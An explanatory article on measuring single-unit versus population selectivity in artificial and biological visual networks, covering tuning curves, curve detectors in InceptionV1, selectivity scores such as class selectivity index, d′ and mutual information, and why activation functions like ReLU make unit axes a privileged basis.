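# Single units or whole populations: measuring selectivity in neural networks and the question of a privileged basis

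## Background: graded stimuli, feature detectors and the two ways to measure a layer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "teapot", through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often examine what these intermediate numbers depend on. For example, one number might rise whenever the picture contains a curve or a dog's snout. This dependence is usually called selectivity. Researchers can measure it one number at a time, or they can test what is recoverable from the whole list at once. The two measurements often agree but can differ, and the choice between them can affect whether later layers appear to detect more complex features than earlier ones.

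### Units, directions and tuning curves

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input, and a unit is one entry in that list. (Many papers call units "neurons", which gets confusing when also discussing real neurons.) Convolutional layers, the standard kind in image networks, apply the same set of filters at every position of the image. In these layers, a unit is one filter, or channel, and each position has its own activation vector.

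An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a direction is any vector of length one in that space. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose a layer has two units and an image gives the activation vector (3, 4). The vector (0.6, 0.8) is a direction because its squared entries add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the projection onto it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The projection onto (1, 0) is 3, which is the activation of the first unit. Looking at one unit is therefore a special case of looking at a direction, in which the direction lies along a coordinate axis.

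The standard way to describe selectivity is the tuning curve, which comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it as the dependence of a neuron's firing on a particular variable. Their classic example is from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found that many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fired most at one orientation and less as the edge turned away from it. The firing rate plotted against orientation forms a bell-shaped curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of units that respond where a finely patterned region meets a smooth one, applies the same kind of plot to an artificial network. A researcher can also draw a tuning curve for a direction by plotting the projection on the vertical axis instead of the unit's activation.

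All of these plots need a graded stimulus, meaning one that varies in steps along a known property. Ordinary photographs contain many different curves, but they work poorly here because the radius of each curve isn't labeled.

### Drawn curves and morphed silhouettes

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, avoided the problem by drawing curves at many orientations and radii. They ran each drawing through InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and recorded the activations of ten units in a middle layer called 3b that seemed to respond to curves. Nobody had trained the network to find curves. Each unit had a preferred orientation, and its activation fell off on either side in a roughly bell-shaped pattern. The best drawings drove activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

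The units were selective for orientation but tolerant of changes in radius. They even responded somewhat to straight edges, which can be thought of as curves of infinite radius. To test whether the units were responding to curvature or to any line at the right orientation, the researchers drew angles as well, and then a series of shapes that went from a sharp angle to a smooth arc. The strongest response rose at every step towards the arc. Comparing one angle with one curve would have shown only that the responses to the two differed, not that the response increased with roundness.

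The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Behaviour on drawings is also only part of the case, since the network normally processes photographs. One of the ten units, 3b:379, activates in only 11% of cases across the photographs, and mostly weakly. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's expected output. The researchers attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. In some support of this, a method for tracing which parts of an image drove the unit often found faint curves that the labeller had missed, but a sceptic could still question the explanation.

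Cammarata and colleagues also separate the statement "this unit detects curves" into several claims: that curves themselves cause the response, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that the unit responds to many kinds of curves; and that it has no meaningful secondary function. They further claim that the units together cover every orientation, but a plot of the ten units' preferred orientations shows two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They suggest that this is partly because some other units respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

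Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested the same network with the same kind of drawn curves but measured directions instead of units. She found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Some directions behaved much like the known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations inside the gaps, where no curve unit did. Gorton calls this a very early report and gives chosen examples without a systematic count, so the results don't establish a general rate. They do show that a layer can encode a feature even when a search through its units finds no dedicated detector for it.

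Neuroscientists run tests of the same design on living brains. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, recorded from 99 neurons in two macaques' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area on which object recognition depends. They sorted eight silhouettes, including a camel, a jeep and a jug, into four pairs and generated nine intermediate shapes between the members of each pair. Each pair made a "morph line" of 11 stimuli. Some neurons fired for only a short stretch of a line, and others changed their firing gradually along the whole line.

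To put a number on this, they computed a sparseness score for each neuron. For firing rates r₁ to rₙ over n stimuli,

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

S is 0 for a neuron that fires equally to every stimulus and 1 for a neuron that fires to only one. With four stimuli and rates of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the squared mean is 4 and the mean square is 10, so S = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Neurons' scores on one morph line were strongly correlated with their scores on another (0.70 for the third and fourth lines). The correlation between a neuron's highest score on any morph line and its score on the distinct silhouettes, leaving out the pair from that line, was 0.90. Neurons therefore seem to be about equally selective across different sets of stimuli.

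Equal steps along different lines of graded stimuli are not necessarily equal amounts of change, so one tenth of the way from one silhouette to another may not match one tenth of the way between a different pair. Zhivago and Arun therefore checked only whether the same neurons were sharply tuned across lines, and did not compare the size of the scores. An earlier experiment, on shapes that varied in properties such as curvature and aspect ratio, had found no clear correlation of this sort. Zhivago and Arun suggest that those stimuli changed the responses a lot along one dimension and very little along another. That may well be right, but as they say, settling it would require testing the same neurons with both kinds of stimuli.

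### The hierarchy claim

Each of these experiments concerns detectors at some stage of a visual system. The claim that has attracted the most interest is that later layers detect more complex features. The evidence for it is a depth trend, which is a rise or fall in some measure from early layers to late ones.

The idea of a feature detector is older than modern networks. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the neocognitron, an early ancestor of today's image networks, on the first discoveries in cat cortex, made about twenty years earlier. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) recounts that it contained "C-cells", which were selective for a feature wherever it appeared in the image. The same essay notes that researchers now tend to name a unit after whatever it is most selective for, as in "snout detector" or "car detector". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers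 of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes what neuroscientists call the "standard model", in which neurons in V1 respond to simple stimuli, neurons in IT respond to high-level ones, and complexity grows in between.

Image networks copy this layout only loosely, since their designers fix the sequence of layers and training determines what each unit does. Even so, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* points out that first-layer units often become selective for orientation and for the fineness of a pattern, much like neurons in V1. InceptionV1 also shows a small trend with depth in its curve units, which Cammarata and colleagues found in four consecutive layers. In the first two, units that prefer one orientation also respond to the opposite one. This second response is gone by layer 3b. In the next layer, a unit that at first looks like another curve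 detector actually responds to the tops of cups and pans at an angle.

In the best-known attempt to measure the hierarchy in people, *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) took existing brain scans of two men who had looked at 1,870 natural photographs and ran the same photographs through an eight-layer image classifier. For each voxel, the smallest block of tissue a brain scan resolves, they fitted a weighted sum of each layer's activations to predict the voxel's response, then assigned the voxel to the layer that predicted it best. In the first man, the average assigned layer was 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 5.0 for LO, an object-selective area further along the ventral stream (the brain's pathway for recognising objects). The second man's averages rose in the same order. Networks of the same architecture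 with random weights did not reproduce the progression, so it depends on what the layers learned in training.

Other groups have since found the same ordering with other methods. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* matched layers to brain areas by the pattern of similarities between images, and *Brain2GAN* reproduced the progression with electrodes in macaques. But a good statistical match doesn't show that the matched layer and area do the same job. Sexton and Love (2022) tested this more strictly in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. They translated recorded brain activity into a layer's activations, fed the result into the network in place of an image, and checked whether the network still produced the right output. Every area they tested, including V1, worked best with late layers.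 They suspect that signals from late visual areas flow back to early ones, which would let V1 carry information about object category even though most of its activity follows simple properties of the image.

### Two readings of "detects"

The claim that "later layers detect more complex features" can mean two things. It can mean that some units in a late layer detect a complex feature F, so checking the units one by one would turn up an F detector. It can also mean that F is easy to read out from the late layer as a whole, meaning that a linear decoder (a weighted sum of all the units, fitted to predict F) does well on stimuli not used in the fitting.

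Güçlü and van Gerven report evidence from both whole layers and single units in one paper, and the two kinds agree. They assigned voxels using weighted sums over whole layers. They also had a volunteer look at pictures of what drives each of 1,888 units and sort the units into classes. In layer 1, 99% of the units fell into low-level classes such as edges and contrast, and in layer 5, 55% fell into high-level classes such as object parts.

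Single-unit and population measures can also disagree, even for a feature as simple as orientation. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation is decodable from macaque brain scans from V1 through to IT, with varying accuracy, while the information spreads over more and more voxels along the way. So a simple feature can remain decodable at a late stage even when no small group of sharply tuned responses accounts for it.

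The readings can diverge for a geometrical reason. In the earlier layer with two units, if the first unit's activation equals the curvature of a line and the second's equals its brightness, a dim curve gives (5, 0) and a bright straight line gives (0, 5). The first unit is then a perfect curvature detector. We can rotate the coordinates by keeping every point where it is and describing it with new axes along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The dim curve becomes (3, −4) and the bright straight line becomes (4, 3). The new first unit responds to both, slightly more to the straight line, and the new second unit's activation falls with curvature and rises with brightness, so neither is a curvature detector any more.

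The readout, however, is exactly as good as before. Subtracting 0.8 times the new second unit from 0.6 times the new first gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for the dim curve and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for the bright straight line, which are the original curvature values. More generally, if R is the rotation, x an activation vector and w the decoder's weights, then (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. Any linear decoder in the old coordinates therefore has a counterpart in the new ones that gives the same output for every stimulus.

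Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about brains. A neuron's tuning curve is the projection of the population's responses onto one axis, and many different sets of axes fit the same responses. Most rotations of the axes mix the tuning curves thoroughly, although one that only swaps two neurons leaves the set of curves unchanged. Rotation doesn't change the distances between response patterns, and it doesn't change a linear decoder's performance if the noise is equally strong in every direction. This condition matters for neurons, but much less for an artificial network that gives the same activations each time it receives the same image.

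Conversely, if a linear decoder can read F from a layer, then some rotation puts one of the new axes along the decoder's weights, and the unit on that axis tracks F. Saying that a layer makes F easy to read out therefore amounts to saying that a unit detects F under some choice of axes. The claim that one of the network's actual units detects F is stronger, because it requires the F direction to lie along one of the original axes.

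The value of that extra strength depends on where the axes came from. If the next layer only took weighted sums of the activations, an engineer could rotate this layer and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The network would behave identically but have entirely different units, so there would be little reason to care what the original units responded to. Many networks, though, apply a function to each unit separately, and a common choice sets every negative value to zero. A layer with that function could not have produced the −4 in the example above, which hints that its axes may form a privileged basis, a set of axes that something in the architecture or training distinguishes from their rotations. Before counting detectors layer by layer, researchers therefore need to establish whether the unit axes are more than a choice of coordinates.

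## Selectivity measures and what a rotation does to each

To test whether a layer's unit axes are special, a researcher can score the units for selectivity, rotate the layer's coordinates and score the new units in the same way. The result depends heavily on which of at least a dozen selectivity measures the researcher uses. Rotation almost always changes some of them, can't change others, and makes a few meaningless because a rotated unit can take negative values.

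### Scores for a single unit

Studies of image classifiers often use the class selectivity index from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, write it as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε).

μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when a unit never responds. For a convolutional unit, the activation is first averaged over all positions in the image. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

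The index uses only averages, so it leaves out how much the responses vary around them. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.5. If the responses in each group stay close to their mean, the unit separates dogs from other things very well, but if they vary widely it barely separates them at all. The score d′ ("d-prime") accounts for this by dividing the difference between the means by the typical spread:

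d′ = (μ_F − μ_notF) / √[(σ_F² + σ_notF²) / 2],

where F is the feature and σ is the standard deviation within each group. With standard deviations of 0.5, the dog unit has a d′ of 4. With standard deviations of 4, its d′ is 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low index. For example, a unit might respond to ten equally common classes with activations of exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Its index would be (10 − 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.33, even though its activation identifies the class every time.

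Mutual information handles this case better. It is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the response:

I(F; r) = H(r) − H(r | F),

where the entropy H measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is. The ten-class unit gets 3.32 bits, the most that any unit could have about ten equally common classes. To compute the score on real activations, *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) sorts each unit's activations into ten bins and counts how often each bin occurs. It then divides the result by the entropy of the feature, so that scores for different features are comparable.

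The same study distinguishes units that respond more to one of four target directions from units that respond less to one of them. A unit that is active for only one direction and a unit that is silent for only one direction have the same mutual information, 0.81 bits. Their class selectivity indices are 1 and 0.2, because the index compares the class that gets the strongest response with the rest, and the second unit responds equally strongly to three classes.

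For a graded stimulus, the simplest score is the correlation between a unit's activation and the feature's value. To score a whole layer, researchers can use the unit with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They should choose that unit on one set of stimuli and score it on another, because among thousands of units, some will correlate well with any feature by chance. Correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall in activation as the feature's value increases. A curve unit with a bell-shaped response to orientation could have a near-zero correlation with orientation, even though its mutual information with orientation is high.

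Some scores don't involve a feature at all. One is the sparseness score S that Zhivago and Arun used, which neuroscientists call lifetime sparseness when they compute it over one neuron's responses to many stimuli. Another is kurtosis:

K = [(1/n) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)⁴] / s⁴ − 3,

where r̄ is the mean response and s the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and the score rises when most of the variation comes from rare, very large responses. Both scores show how choosy a unit is, but neither shows what it is choosy about. They also depend on the stimuli. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, tested this by taking neurons' responses to 806 photographs and adding 100 repeats drawn from each neuron's more effective images. The neurons' mean kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47, although the neurons were the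 same.

### Different conclusions about the same unit

Gale and colleagues compared several of these scores on AlexNet, an early image classifier. They kept the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly and scored 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. The scores included the class selectivity index and precision, which is the share of a unit's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had counted a unit as an "object detector" if its precision was above 0.75.

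Many units in AlexNet seem selective on these two scores, but much less so on a stricter one that Gale and colleagues also computed, recall at perfect precision. This is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image outside the class. In the layer called fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit they tested had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08. Unit 255 in fc7 had that score for Monarch butterflies, along with an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97, so at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

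Unit 1199 in layer fc6 shows where the gap comes from. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 are Monarchs, so its precision is 0.98. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and precision leaves out about 95% of them because it counts only the top 60 images. The activations for those remaining Monarchs spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 of them produce no activation at all.

Gale and colleagues also used informedness, which is the share of the class above a threshold plus the share of everything else below it, minus 1, at whichever threshold makes this largest. Unit 1199 has a fairly high score of 0.82, but they object that more than 99% of the images above its threshold are not Monarchs. That figure is less informative about the unit than it seems, because only about one image in 580 is a Monarch. Even a unit that responded to every Monarch and to only 5% of the other images would respond to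 about 29 other images for each Monarch. The low recall at perfect precision is stronger evidence against calling these units detectors, although the test is demanding because a single odd image can lower the recall.

They also generated images that strongly activate each unit and asked volunteers whether they saw a common object in them. For unit 183 in layer conv5, people saw dogs. The real photograph that activated the unit most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest mean activation, which the class selectivity index uses, was "monitor".

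The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds only to ten cat pictures in a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each. Its class selectivity index is 1, but its precision over the top 1,000 images is only 0.11, because the other 990 places go to images that don't activate it. Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology, and that seems right. But a claim that later layers contain more detectors means little unless it uses the same score and cutoff for every layer.

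### Neurons with a least favourite stimulus

Precision is one of several scores that use only a unit's strongest responses. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines another, a different "class selectivity index" based on the labels of the images that activate a neuron most, with more weight on the images that activate it more strongly. These scores suit a unit that stays inactive until a particular feature appears, but they work poorly for a unit whose weakest responses are also to something specific.

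Many neurons in visual cortex seem to be like this. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a mid-level visual area. An animal can't view a million pictures in an experiment, so they trained networks to predict each neuron's responses and used these "digital twins" to screen 1.2 million photographs. They kept only neurons for which the twin's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to new images, which left 443 in V1 and 205 in V4.

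The neurons ranged continuously from sparse, with strong responses to a few images, to non-sparse, with responses above and below a higher baseline. For the non-sparse neurons, the least activating images had as much in common as the most activating ones did. A V4 neuron, for example, might fire most to a particular kind of contour and least to a particular texture. Judging by eye, Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a neuron's most and least activating features, so one did not appear to be simply the opposite of the other.

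To see what happens between the extremes, they placed about 200,000 computer-generated images on a two-dimensional map for each V4 neuron. One coordinate was the image's similarity to the neuron's least activating images and the other was its similarity to the most activating ones, both measured by a separate network trained on human similarity ratings. In many non-sparse neurons, predicted activity rose smoothly from one corner of the map to the other. A linear fit explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing only one extreme also made the fit worse. For sparse neurons, the least activating images made almost no difference.

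A score based on top responses would at best find the neuron's preferred feature and miss the suppressive one. The neuron would also have low lifetime sparseness, which would make it look unselective. Mutual information is a better measure here because a neuron that uses its whole range has a higher response entropy, H(r), and if its responses are also reliable, it carries more information about the stimulus.

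The size of the effect is uncertain because the smooth gradients are in predicted responses, and the predictions explain only 23% of the variance. The twins also predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well enough to include. Karantzas and colleagues checked the extremes against real recordings, using a small set of test images that the twins had not trained on. In non-sparse neurons, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to produce firing below baseline. This directly supports the existence of the suppressive end, but the evidence for the shape of the response between the extremes comes mostly from the models.

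### Scores for a whole layer

The usual population measure is the accuracy of a linear decoder. For a feature that is either present or absent, the decoder predicts "present" when its weighted sum w·x is above a fitted threshold. Its accuracy is the share of held-out stimuli it classifies correctly, which the researcher compares with chance. For a graded feature, the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and true values. A decoder can put all its weight on one unit, so apart from fitting errors, it should do at least as well as the best single unit. A high score shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers use it.

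Researchers can also compare stimuli with each other, without choosing a feature. They compute the distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli and put the distances in a table. Two layers, or a layer and a brain area, are similar in this sense if pairs that are far apart in one table are also far apart in the other.

Population sparseness measures whether a stimulus activates a few neurons strongly or many neurons about equally. Researchers compute it with the same formulas as lifetime sparseness or kurtosis, but apply them to all neurons' responses to one stimulus instead of one neuron's responses to all stimuli.

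A population can be highly sparse without having any population-level selectivity, as an example from Lehky and colleagues shows. In it, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus, and one neuron fires at 100. The population is extremely sparse, with a kurtosis of about 95, but its responses carry no information about the stimulus. Every stimulus produces the same pattern, so a decoder can only guess.

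They also showed that population sparseness and single-neuron selectivity differ in practice. They recorded from 674 neurons in macaque IT and analyzed responses to the 806 photographs that every neuron had been tested on. An earlier study with less data had concluded that the response statistics across photographs and across neurons were identical. In the larger dataset, the median kurtosis was 1.88 for a single neuron across photographs and 9.61 for a single photograph across neurons.

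Part of the gap arises because some neurons are more active than others, as in the example with 100 neurons. When Lehky and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by its own mean, the population figure fell to 7.98, while the single-neuron figure stayed at 1.88 because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. They attribute most of the remaining gap to differences among neurons in the range of their firing rates. On the sparseness score S, the same correction lowered the population figure from 0.56 to 0.36 and left the single-neuron figure at 0.29, so a researcher using only S might have concluded that the two were nearly the same.

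### Why rotation leaves a ridge decoder alone

As the previous section showed, the weights Qw reproduce a decoder's output after any rotation Q. Measured accuracy stays the same only if the fitting procedure finds those weights.

Most procedures choose the weights that minimise the prediction error on the training stimuli plus a penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting. Ridge decoders use the penalty λ Σwᵢ², which is λ times the squared length of w. Suppose w* minimises the total in the old coordinates. In the new coordinates, Qw* makes the same predictions and has the same length, so its total is the same. No other weights v can have a lower total, because Qᵀv, which is v rotated back, would then have a lower total than w* in the old coordinates. The fitted weights therefore rotate with the data, and the decoder gives the same output for every held-out stimulus.

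With no penalty, the argument covers stretching as well as rotating. If the new activations are Ax for any invertible matrix A, the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give the same predictions as before. (If there are more units than training stimuli, many weightings fit equally well and the result depends on which one the software picks. Picking the shortest, as is common, restores the invariance to rotation but not to stretching.)

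Rotation also preserves distances, since ‖Qxᵢ − Qxⱼ‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. Leavitt and Morcos use a related method, canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another's. It treats a layer as identical to a rotated or stretched copy of itself. Rotation can change other comparisons between activation patterns. Some researchers measure the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation, which involves subtracting each pattern's average over the units. That average is proportional to the projection onto the direction that gives every unit equal weight. A rotation puts different units on the axes and so changes that direction.

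### A rotation by 45 degrees

A small example with two independent features, a and b, each present in half of the stimuli, shows how a rotation affects the other scores. Unit 1 has an activation of 1 when a is present and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 does the same for b. The four equally common stimuli (neither, a only, b only, both) give the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the new unit 1 is (a + b)/√2 and unit 2 is (b − a)/√2, so the patterns become (0, 0), (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0).

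| Score for feature a | Unit 1 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
| d′ | infinite | 2 | −2 |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Precision, top quarter of stimuli | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear decoder scores 100% both times. Before the rotation, it reads *a* from unit 1 alone. Afterwards, it recovers *a* exactly by subtracting the new unit 2 from the new unit 1 and dividing by √2.

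For the new unit 1, the class selectivity index compares a mean of 1.06 when a is present with 0.35 when it is absent, which gives 0.5. For the new unit 2, the means are −0.35 and 0.35, which sum to zero, so the index is undefined. With the tiny ε that Leavitt and Morcos use, the formula would give about 7 million, although the index should lie between 0 and 1. Lifetime sparseness for unit 2 is also out of range, at 1.33 when the maximum should be 1.

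When Leavitt and Morcos compute the index for rotated versions of trained layers, they first subtract each new unit's lowest value to avoid negative values. In the example, this gives the new unit 2 a reasonable index of 0.5 for the absence of a. But this fix is unreliable because the lowest value can come from a single stimulus. If one rare stimulus drove the new unit 1 down to −10 and barely changed its means, the shift would add 10 to both means and the index would drop from 0.5 to about 0.03. Adding a constant to a unit doesn't change its correlation, d′ or (with suitable bins) mutual information, so these measures are safer for comparing original units with rotated ones.

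Precision has the opposite problem, since the rotation can leave it unchanged. The strongest quarter of responses in the new unit 1 all come from stimuli with both features, so the unit looks like a perfect detector for a and also for b. Recall at perfect precision does fall, from 1 to 0.5, because stimuli with only a produce the same activation as stimuli with only b.

Population sparseness also depends on the choice of axes, even though it uses every unit at once. The rotation changes the pattern for "b only" from (0, 1), the sparsest possible for two units, to (0.71, 0.71), the least sparse.

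### When a decoder does depend on the axes

The proof for ridge decoders relies on a penalty that depends only on the length of w. Some researchers instead use an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wᵢ|, which tends to set most weights to exactly zero. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows that learning with a squared penalty is invariant to every orthogonal transformation, whereas learning with an L1 penalty is generally invariant only to special cases such as swapping units. In the example, the weights for a are (1, 0) before the rotation, and the L1 penalty is λ. Afterwards the weights are (0.71, −0.71), and the penalty is 1.41λ for the same predictions. In a layer of 4,096 units, a rotation can make the L1 penalty up to 64 times as large without changing the decoder's predictions.

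This can greatly affect accuracy when stimuli are scarce. Ng, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with many irrelevant inputs. With an L1 penalty, the number of training examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng also proved a lower bound for any rotation-invariant learning method, which *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) gives as at least linear growth in the worst case. Intuitively, a rotation-invariant method can't benefit from the relevant inputs lying on a few of the axes, since it would do equally well if they didn't. An L1 decoder's accuracy therefore depends on both how readable a feature is and how few units carry it. If an L1 decoder beats a ridge decoder on a small training set, that is some evidence that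 the feature lies close to the unit axes.

Standardising each unit is a less obvious way to lose the invariance. Many researchers rescale every unit to a standard deviation of 1 before they fit a decoder. Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. After standardising, a ridge penalty treats them alike. If the layer is first rotated by 45 degrees, both new units have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and standardising shrinks them equally. The standard deviation along the weak unit's original direction is then still 100 times smaller than along the other's, and the ridge penalty makes any feature along it hard to decode. Rescaling all units by one common factor, or standardising once and then rotating, avoids this problem.

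Thresholding can destroy information about a feature. Suppose a researcher records only whether each unit is above zero. In the original coordinates of the example, this changes nothing because the activations are already 0 or 1. After the rotation, "a only" and "both" give the same record, with the first unit on and the second off, so no decoder can read b from it with more than 75% accuracy. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do between layers, loses less information here. A linear decoder can still classify both features perfectly, but no weighted sum of the two units, even with a constant added, reproduces the value of either feature exactly.

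## When an activation function makes the unit axes special

Whether a network could just as easily have had a rotated version of a layer depends on the activation function, which the layer applies to its weighted sums before passing them on.

### Rotating a network with no activation function

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with the simplest case, a two-layer network that only takes weighted sums:

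f(x) = W₂W₁x.

The hidden layer's activation vector is W₁x. If we replace the first weights W₁ with QW₁ and the second weights W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, where Q is any rotation, the changes cancel because QᵀQ is the identity. The network therefore gives the same output for every input. Both versions have the same architecture, and that architecture gives no reason to prefer either one.

In the first section, we rotated the axes to lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which turned the vector (5, 0) into (3, −4). A next layer with weights (0.6, −0.8) still recovers the 5.

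ReLU, the most common activation function, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is an elementwise function, meaning that the layer applies it to each unit separately. Adding ReLU to the original network leaves (5, 0) unchanged. In the rotated network, it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), so the next layer computes 1.8 instead of 5.

Changing the next layer's weights wouldn't help. Like (5, 0), the hidden vector (2.6, 1.8) passes through ReLU unchanged in the original network, so later layers can distinguish the two. The rotation takes (2.6, 1.8) to (3, −1), which ReLU turns into (3, 0), the same output it gives for the rotated (5, 0). No later layer can then distinguish the two inputs, whatever its weights.

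### Which changes ReLU permits

Some changes of coordinates do survive ReLU. Swapping two units is harmless if the next layer's weights swap too. To find all of the harmless changes, let A be an invertible matrix that acts on the vector just before the activation function. In general, the next layer can undo A only if there is a matrix B such that

ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x.

The next layer can then multiply its weights by the inverse of B. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) call the set of all such A the activation function's intertwiner group in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. For ReLU, three kinds of test input are enough to determine this group. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and aₖᵢ is the entry of A in row k and column i.

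1. Try x = eᵢ. ReLU leaves eᵢ alone, so the right-hand side is column i of B. The left-hand side is column i of A with any negative entries set to zero.
2. Try x = −eᵢ. ReLU turns this into the zero vector, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is zero only if column i of A has no negative entries. This holds for every column, and with the first step it means that B = A.
3. Try x = eᵢ − eⱼ. ReLU turns this into eᵢ, so the right-hand side is column i of A. Comparing the entries in row k gives aₖᵢ = max(0, aₖᵢ − aₖⱼ). If aₖᵢ and aₖⱼ were both positive, the right-hand side would be smaller than the left. Each row of A therefore has at most one positive entry.

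Since A is invertible, no row can be all zeros and no two rows can have their positive entries in the same column. So A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. All such changes do work, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) for any positive c. (Letting the next layer add a constant makes no difference, since x = 0 forces the constant to be zero.)

A rotation or reflection must also preserve lengths, so every multiplier must be 1 and only the permutations remain. A layer with two units can be rotated through any angle, but the only rotations or reflections compatible with ReLU are leaving the units alone and swapping them. A rotation drawn at random has zero probability of being a permutation.

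The derivation requires the equation to hold for every x, but x may not take every value in a particular network. The axes matter to the extent that the activation function clips the layer's weighted sums. If the layer's biases were so large that these sums were always positive, ReLU would leave them unchanged, and the layer could be rotated as freely as a linear one.

The permitted changes map the set of positive unit axes to itself, and Godfrey and colleagues also prove that any other finite set of rays with this property consists of unit axes or their negatives. A diagonal direction fails because rescaling tilts it. For example, doubling the first unit turns (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.8), which mixes the two units in a different ratio. So someone who knew only which changes preserve the function could work out which lines the units lie on.

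Rescaling a ReLU unit can change population measures but leaves single-unit measures essentially the same. A researcher can double the unit's incoming weights and bias, halve its outgoing weights, and get a network that behaves identically. The unit's correlation with a feature, its class selectivity index, its d′ and its lifetime sparseness all stay the same (apart from the effect of the tiny ε in the index). Distances between activation vectors change, however, and so may the accuracy of a ridge decoder, which penalises large weights. Population measures don't change under rotations, but a ReLU network doesn't permit those. Godfrey and colleagues therefore built versions of two standard similarity measures that are unaffected by permutations and rescalings instead of rotations.

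### Other activation functions

A similar argument covers smooth activation functions. If a row of A had two non-zero entries, a and b, that row of the equation would make σ(ax₁ + bx₂ + …), where σ is the activation function, equal to a weighted sum of σ(x₁), σ(x₂) and so on. Differentiating both sides with respect to x₁ and then x₂ gives ab σ″(ax₁ + bx₂ + …) on the left and zero on the right, because each term on the right contains only one input. So σ″ must be zero everywhere, which makes σ a straight line. Any smooth activation function that isn't a straight line therefore rules out mixing units, and these functions differ only in which rescalings they allow.

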